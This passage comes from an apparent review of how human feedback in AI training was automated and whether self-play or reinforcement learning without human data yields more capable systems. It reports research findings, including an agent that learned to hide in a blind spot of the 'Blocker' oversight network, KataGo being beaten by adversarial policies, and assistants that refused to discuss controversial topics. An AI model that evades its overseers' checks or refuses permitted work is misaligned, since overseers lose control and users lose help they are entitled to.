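With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned eight tasks nearly as well as they did from the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and an agent rarely overtakes one by chance. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody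 had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

People couldn't make all their comparisons at the start and then leave. When the reward model learned only from early clips, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training, though they let it slow down. Their system asked for comparisons at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the amount of practice so far. The number needed to extend training from T to 2T is then

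∫ c/t dt (from T to 2T) = c · ln 2

which is the same for every T. Each doubling of the practice costs the same number of extra comparisons, so the human share keeps shrinking while the total keeps growing. The researchers chose this schedule and did not show that training requires it. They also had little reason to save more labour, since about $36 of human time at the US minimum wage went with about $25 of computing.

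### A veto that a network learned to copy

Comparisons come after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent an action it must never take. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down Atari game, replace any catastrophic action with a safe one before it reached the game, and penalize the agent for proposing it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It then supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

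Since nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent each of these events at the last moment without being good at the game. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With the Blocker, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

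Penalties alone didn't work, because the agent forgot them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Oversight therefore had to be permanent, but an automated system could provide it instead of a person.

Road Runner was harder. An agent can earn extra points in that game by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker at first prevented this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

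Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour the method would need elsewhere:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to check one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided it that well from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

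A well-behaved agent therefore takes more human labor to supervise this way, because its dangerous actions are rare. The researchers suggested having agents deliberately look for catastrophes, or calling in the person only when the agent enters unfamiliar situations.

Robotics researchers are still working on this handover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that let people correct a robot during training generally still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In the paper's own system, a second agent learns alongside the robot and takes over deciding when to step in and how to correct it. People can still intervene for safety.

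### InstructGPT and its 40 contractors

InstructGPT brought the reward model to general-purpose language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced at least 198,000 comparisons.

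The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. In tasks where the models were supposed to use only the information provided, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

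Ouyang and colleagues also tested an existing alternative that needed no new human judgements. They trained GPT-3 on two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the public tasks, which tend to be ones a program can score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

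The reward model predicted a contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor's choices did. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and the model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors it hadn't learned from. Neither figure measures whether the choices were right.

The reward model scored the answers, but Ouyang and colleagues decided what the scores should measure. They told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to guess too much about how people would use the answer. They acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

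### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers complained that their contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the trained assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human judgements of helpfulness.

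**Critique and revision.** The first stage starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not trained to be harmless. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers instruct the same model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against doing it.

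The procedure repeats this four times for each prompt, drawing an instruction at random from 16 principles each time. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the language model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and in large models they made little difference compared with asking for a revision directly. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

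**AI comparisons.** In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under one of 16 principles, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probability it gives to each option as the label, so a 70% preference is recorded as 70% instead of as a definite choice. They train a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then continue as in RLHF.

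They also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. This made it overconfident, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which kept the direction of each judgement but greatly weakened it. In the formula RLHF uses for comparisons, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 4.6, and a 60% preference to about 0.4.

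Contractors judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But a change in instructions complicated the comparison between human and AI judges. The human labels were collected when the instructions asked only for the more harmless answer, which favoured evasion. For the final test, the researchers told contractors to prefer answers that explained an objection over those that avoided the subject. The AI labels could follow this new aim, which the human labels predated. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a developer can change a written objective than of whether humans or AI judge better.

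People remained involved. They had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and they made over 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the finished models. With too much training on AI feedback, the assistant became harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they thought the answers improved.

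### What later work found about constitutions

Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally and wanted a wider group to redevelop them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the resulting set. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that large models could generalise from the single instruction to do what is best for humanity, but that more detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

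In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude that replaced its earlier list of separate principles and explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. As Anthropic automated the labelling, people also wrote more about what the labels should reward.

Having a model criticise its own work has succeeded less consistently. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training and correction through language, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. A separately trained critic or an outside check, such as running the code, helps. But self-criticism can't supply a fact the model lacks. Constitutional AI may have avoided much of this problem, because a model that gives bad advice about wifi can usually recognise the advice as bad.

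### AI and human feedback side by side

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF*. They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, one using human comparisons of summaries and the other using a language model's. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. For the human-feedback model, the figure was 73%. When raters saw the two trained models' summaries side by side, they had no overall preference.

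The results were also close for helpful conversation, at 63% and 64%. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with raters judging 88% of that model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model. AI feedback still helped when the judge was no larger than the model being trained, so the gains didn't depend entirely on copying a stronger model. In these experiments, people wrote the judge's instructions and evaluated the outcome, but made none of the comparisons used to train the AI-feedback model.

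Later work raised doubts about similar gains elsewhere. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues noted that many developers took demonstrations from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and judgements from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's demonstrations alone often worked as well as the whole procedure or better, so much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from making up for poor demonstrations. This criticism applies less to Lee and colleagues' summaries, because their starting model had learned from summaries written by people.

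### Checklists and models that grade themselves

An overall preference doesn't show what the judge liked. A rubric makes this explicit by dividing a good answer into items that a grader can check separately. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used such checklists for questions in medicine and science that have no single correct answer. One way to turn a checklist into a reward is

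r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets item i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises the call in plain language but asks nothing earns 0.7.

In medicine, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than those trained with a judge's single overall rating. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so people did not have to draft every item. Rubrics it wrote without reference answers were less effective. Some of the human work had moved from judging the trained model's answers to supplying good examples, which another model used to decide what to check.

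A model can also grade its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a version of Llama 2 write answers, score them, and train on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test with an AI judge rose from about 10% to about 20%. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related method for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model compared its own answers using rubrics, some of them written by people, and the developers kept updating its judgement with results from tasks that a program could check. Those results address the problem of shared blind spots only to the extent that skill at judging checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

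### Rewards and learning rules written by machines

People who stop judging outputs often start writing reward functions instead, and language models can now do some of that work too. Tayal and colleagues describe Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward function as code, reads a summary of how training went, and revises the code. Eureka's developers reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. But Eureka chose between versions of the code using a measure of success that people had already written for each task. Later systems revise the code without a full training run each time, or derive a reward from video demonstrations.

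Researchers have also automated part of the learning method. A reinforcement learning rule specifies how an agent should change after each experience, and people have traditionally designed these rules by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues represented the rule as a neural network. Many agents learned with it in many environments, and an outer process adjusted the rule to increase the agents' reward.

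The rule the researchers discovered from 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games. It also beat several leading methods on tests that weren't used to discover it, and the rules improved when the researchers used more varied environments. The earlier methods didn't use human feedback either, so this step automated the human work of designing rules rather than human judgement. The researchers still chose the environments, each of which came with a score.

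| Step | What people had done | What took it over | Reported result | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | Approved or disapproved of moves as they happened | A model of the trainer's approval | About 66 Tetris lines by game 3 | Mostly stopped by game 5 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Judged behaviour throughout training | A reward model fitted to comparisons | Feedback on under 1% of behaviour | Kept comparing new clips, at a falling rate |
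| Saunders and colleagues, 2017 | Vetoed dangerous actions | The Blocker | No catastrophes in two of three games after about 4.5 hours of human oversight | Corrected its training labels |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Wrote and ranked answers | A reward model for general requests | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time at equal size | Set the criteria and tested the model |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Compared answers for harmlessness | A language model with 16 principles | 182,831 AI comparisons | Rewrote principles and tested the model |
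| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Compared summaries | A language model | 71% preferred to the starting model, against 73% with human feedback | Wrote instructions and tested the model |
| Rubric rewards, 2025 | Gave overall verdicts | An AI grader with a checklist | Up to roughly 30% better than single ratings | Supplied reference answers |
| Oh and colleagues, 2025 | Designed learning rules | A learned rule | Best results on 57 Atari games | Chose environments and the overall aim |

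### Does the pattern lead to no people at all?

The computer scientist Jeff Clune gave the general argument for expecting further replacement in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". He observed that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning once enough computing and data were available. His standard example, like Sutton's, is hand-made features for recognising images. Clune proposed that systems' architectures, learning algorithms and training environments, which people still mostly designed, should be learned too. As evidence that such a process can work, he pointed to evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer, though it took enormous resources.

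The discovered learning rule fits this prediction well because it replaced one of the parts that Clune named. Eureka fits it too. If the pattern continues, machines will next take over writing the principles and rubrics that people write now.

The same history also supports the conclusion that people have moved to decisions that each govern more training. With each key press, a TAMER trainer judged the placement of one Tetris piece or a fraction of a second of driving in Mountain Car. An InstructGPT contractor could produce 36 comparisons with one ranking. In Constitutional AI, 16 principles governed 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 per principle, and rewriting a principle could change thousands of labels without anyone judging another answer. These units aren't equivalent, since writing a good principle takes longer than pressing a key. But the shift helps explain why companies can automate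 so many judgements and still pay people to build tests.

A falling number of human judgements per training run doesn't settle whether human feedback is required, because both accounts predict it. People corrected several failures, but that doesn't show that only people could have corrected them. The game's score would have exposed the endless rally in Pong, and a program could have counted the deaths in Road Runner. When the researchers cleaned up the Blocker's labels, they even used its disagreements with those labels to decide which frames to inspect. The assistant that kept telling users they were valued is a better candidate for a failure that only people could have caught, since no score existed for that problem, but nobody tested whether another language model would have noticed it.

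The history also leaves out failed attempts at automation and tasks for which developers tried AI judges and then went back to people. In every step, people decided what would count as success, whether that was Tetris lines, a game's score or the preferences of contractors. These experiments show that a machine can learn a part when something outside that part measures how well it works, but none of them tested whether a machine could also choose the measure.

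To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to automate the job that people moved to and see whether people have to step in again. They could start two training runs from the same model, principles and rubrics, with people revising these documents whenever they saw a problem in one run and AI systems doing all the revising in the other. Independent raters who didn't know which model was which would then judge both, and researchers would also compare real outcomes where these can be measured. Human raters wouldn't spoil the test, because neither model would train on their judgements.

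Clune's account would gain support if the run without human revision did equally well, and kept doing so with new models and in situations nobody had planned for. If the human-revised run stayed ahead even as the AI systems improved, that would suggest people contribute something at this level that the systems can't yet supply. The rubric experiments provide a little evidence for the second possibility, since rubrics worked better when the model that wrote them had reference answers.

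Researchers should plant faults in the test, because otherwise the two runs might do equally well only because nothing went wrong. For example, they could start both runs with principles that reward the stock reassurance Bai and colleagues had to remove. If the AI systems noticed the problem and rewrote the principles without a hint, they would have done the job that people did in 2022. If they rewarded more of the reassuring phrases instead, a person would still have to notice the problem.

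## Whether systems trained without human data become more capable

Replacing human raters with machines saves labour. Silver and Sutton also expect systems that learn from their own experience to become more capable than systems that learn from people. Evidence from board games supports this claim well, but the evidence is weaker in games where a program has to work with people. Researchers still disagree about whether it holds for language models.

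### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating people. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that earlier versions of the program learned from 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then improved by playing themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the imitation and started from random moves.

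AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and gives out a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulated lines of play, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty on large weights:

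(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and π is the probability the search gave to each move. The network therefore learns to predict the winner and to choose the moves the search would have chosen. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. Even after training, removing the search lowers the program's Elo rating from 5,185 to 3,055.

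To measure the effect of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict moves in amateur games. It played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had trained for several months.

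The human-trained network was the weaker player but was better at predicting people's moves. It picked the actual move in professional games 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won those games, but in their table they report a lower error for the self-taught one, 0.177 against 0.207. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered well-known corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn as beginners.

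These results fit the argument that imitation limits a system, but they don't isolate the value of human games. The network trained on human games learned only by imitation, without self-play. The version that beat Lee did use self-play, but it had an older architecture, and Silver and colleagues estimate that two improvements to the architecture were each worth about 600 Elo points.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison to AlphaGo Zero because it used the same architecture and learning algorithm. However, it started from human games and used some handcrafted features.

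| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master, which used human data, had already gained 1,119 of those points. Removing the human games and features accounts for at most the other 327, and differences in training time or network size could explain part of that. A 327-point gap is still large enough that AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win about 87% of games against Master, and it won 89 out of 100.

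Programs that learned from human games were already superhuman. AlphaGo Lee had beaten a champion, and Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0. The comparison in Go is therefore about how far and how fast a program can surpass people. It doesn't show that human data would have prevented a program from doing so.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the result to two more games with AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method. But Silver and colleagues had already said that their approach was "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

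### Why self-play suits two-player contests

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can learn a safe way to play without knowing anything about its opponent. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Here x and y are the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and u is the first player's average payoff. Both sides of the equation equal what is called the value of the game. A first player who plays the best x gets at least this value on average against anyone, including people with a style she has never seen. She might do better if she knew her opponent's habits.

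In cooperative games, a program that learns only by playing with copies of itself may not play well with people. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The program and its copies will settle on one side and score perfectly. If it then meets French drivers, who keep right, there is a 50% chance that it has learned the wrong side. More practice with copies won't help, because nothing in the game makes right better than left, so the program has to learn something about the drivers.

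The theorem describes a perfect strategy, and self-play may not find one. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. It steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, and human players later learned to do the same. A program can be superhuman in ordinary games and still fail in positions that rarely come up when it plays itself.

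### Games where human data helped

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. A match between two players is zero-sum, but there are around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A program that starts by playing at random is very unlikely to build an advanced army and use it well, so it may never learn that this is a good strategy.

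"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, which first learned from 971,000 human games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and further training against versions of itself raised this to 99.8%. During this second stage, the researchers penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from human play and often rewarded it for following the opening of a particular human game. An agent trained without the human data was far weaker. Human data clearly saved a lot of exploration, though this experiment doesn't show what a much longer run from scratch could achieve.

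OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, beat the world champions in 2019 without learning from human games. However, its engineers built human knowledge into the task by rewarding intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, and scripting some decisions, such as which items to buy.

Diplomacy more directly tests the difference between competition and cooperation. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, and each needs help from others to make progress. In no-press Diplomacy, they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. In "No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It reached superhuman performance in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it learned conventions that were incompatible with those of agents that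 had started from human data.

Meta's researchers then changed the training so that self-play stayed close to human play. Their next agent, Diplodocus, chose its strategy π to maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ is a model's prediction of what a person would do and λ sets how much the agreement matters. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty to keep a language model near its starting point. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third on an Elo scale. The contrast between the two-player and seven-player results is informative because the game's basic rules for moving armies stay the same. It isn't perfectly clean, since seven players also make the game more complicated.

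Self-play can succeed in games with more than two players. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after learning only from games against itself. But poker requires much less cooperation than some other multiplayer games.

In the fully cooperative game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. "On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained through self-play worked very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated people, they did much worse than agents that had trained with such a model. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns to rely on its partner stepping aside at the right moment, which a person may not do.

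Strouse, McKee and colleagues later solved much of this problem without human data ("Collaborating with Humans without Human Data", 2021). They trained many agents by self-play, saved copies at different stages of training, from unskilled to expert, and trained a new agent to cook with all of them. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained on a model of human play, and they preferred working with it. So the earlier agents may have failed because they had trained with too few kinds of partner. Simulated partners can supply that variety if the task is small enough for them to cover most of what people might do.

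### A human start in formal mathematics

AlphaProof combines the two approaches, since it started from human proofs and then generated far more of its own. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks every step, which provides a reliable reward without a mathematician having to read the proofs.

Finding enough problems was harder, because mathematicians have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them. For difficult problems, it generated variations and practised on them before returning to the original.

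Humans wrote only about 0.1% of the proofs AlphaProof trained on, but that share understates their importance. Training on the human proofs first made AlphaProof more likely to try reasonable steps. Without that start, a program writing random steps in Lean might never prove an interesting theorem, whereas a Go program that plays itself gets a winner from every game, however badly both sides play.

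### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In the best-known experiment of this kind with language models, Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it how people reason through a problem. They suspected that human demonstrations would limit what the model could discover, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking behind an answer.

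For each maths, coding or logic question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct answers and a required format. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each answer with the others:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training makes the right answers more likely because each has an advantage A of about +1.73, and makes the wrong ones less likely because each has an A of about −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

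The model produced about 5.3 million answers for the program to score over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised this to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

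R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly on writing and general questions. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 from the same starting model in several stages. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, prepared partly by having annotators tidy up R1-Zero's output. It then used more reinforcement learning, trained the model on a broader set of examples that included writing, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models.

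| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | After reasoning-focused reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
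| ArenaHard, preferred answers | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

The conversational examples greatly improved the model's ability to follow instructions but made it worse at mathematics and science. Guo and colleagues attribute this decline to the small number of examples. Later training reversed most of it, but R1-Zero still scores higher on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced its performance.

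R1's improvement is weaker evidence for human feedback than it seems. Much of its gain on ArenaHard came in the last stage, which used a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. The judging instructions also came from ArenaHard, so the training may have suited this test particularly well. R1-Zero lacked a standard for good writing, which DeepSeek supplied partly through human-edited examples and partly through AI feedback.

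R1-Zero started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They conclude that models like this already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which reinforcement learning brings out. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without human demonstrations of reasoning at one stage of training, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human games at any stage.

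### What pass@k measures

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a language model already knows, human text still limits the finished system. To find out, researchers compare how often a model solves a problem at the first attempt with how often it solves it at least once in many attempts. They call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, and assuming independent attempts,

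pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

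| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model would be more useful to a mathematician with an automatic proof checker and plenty of computing time, because the checker could pick out the base model's rare success on B.

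### The argument that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models on the first attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and images, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

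During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. The trained models produced solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability. Six different training algorithms gave similar results.

A base model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On a test of school arithmetic, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

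Yue and colleagues contrast this with Go, where reinforcement learning discovered new strategies. They found that a language model could gain new abilities from distillation, in which it learns from solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised the share of problems the model solved at least once, however many attempts it was given. They don't rule out that reinforcement learning could do the same, and they suggest longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment.

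Shao and colleagues provided more support for this view in "Spurious Rewards" (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened the model's existing habits. Models from other families gained much less, so results from Qwen alone are a poor basis for general conclusions.

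### The argument that training adds abilities

Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia replied in 2025 with "ProRL" (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, with measures to keep its answers varied. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and pass@k still got worse at high k on some mathematics tests. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the training built on distillation rather than replacing it.

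In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how sharpening could itself produce new abilities. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model hasn't learned a new kind of step, but it can now sometimes solve a problem it almost never solved before.

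One test used invented systems of algebra that were unlikely to appear in the models' training text. The models trained only on one-step problems and were then tested on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps. Some skills got worse, however, because training increases the average reward even if performance on a few problems falls.

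Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success is below about 2.3% per attempt, because a model that fails 128 times in a row is unlikely to have a higher success rate. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues could fairly call the same improvement sharpening rather than a new ability.

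Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, criticise pass@256 as a summary of what training does. The usual method makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, which already puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't improve this figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems.

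Both effects appeared in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

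Chen and colleagues then designed a method that concentrates training on such problems. It raised pass@256 by 10 points on AIME 2025, or three of the test's 30 problems, but by 0.4 points or less on three other tests. Their experiments show that an overall decline can hide real gains, but not yet that the gains are large.

### The dispute in 2026

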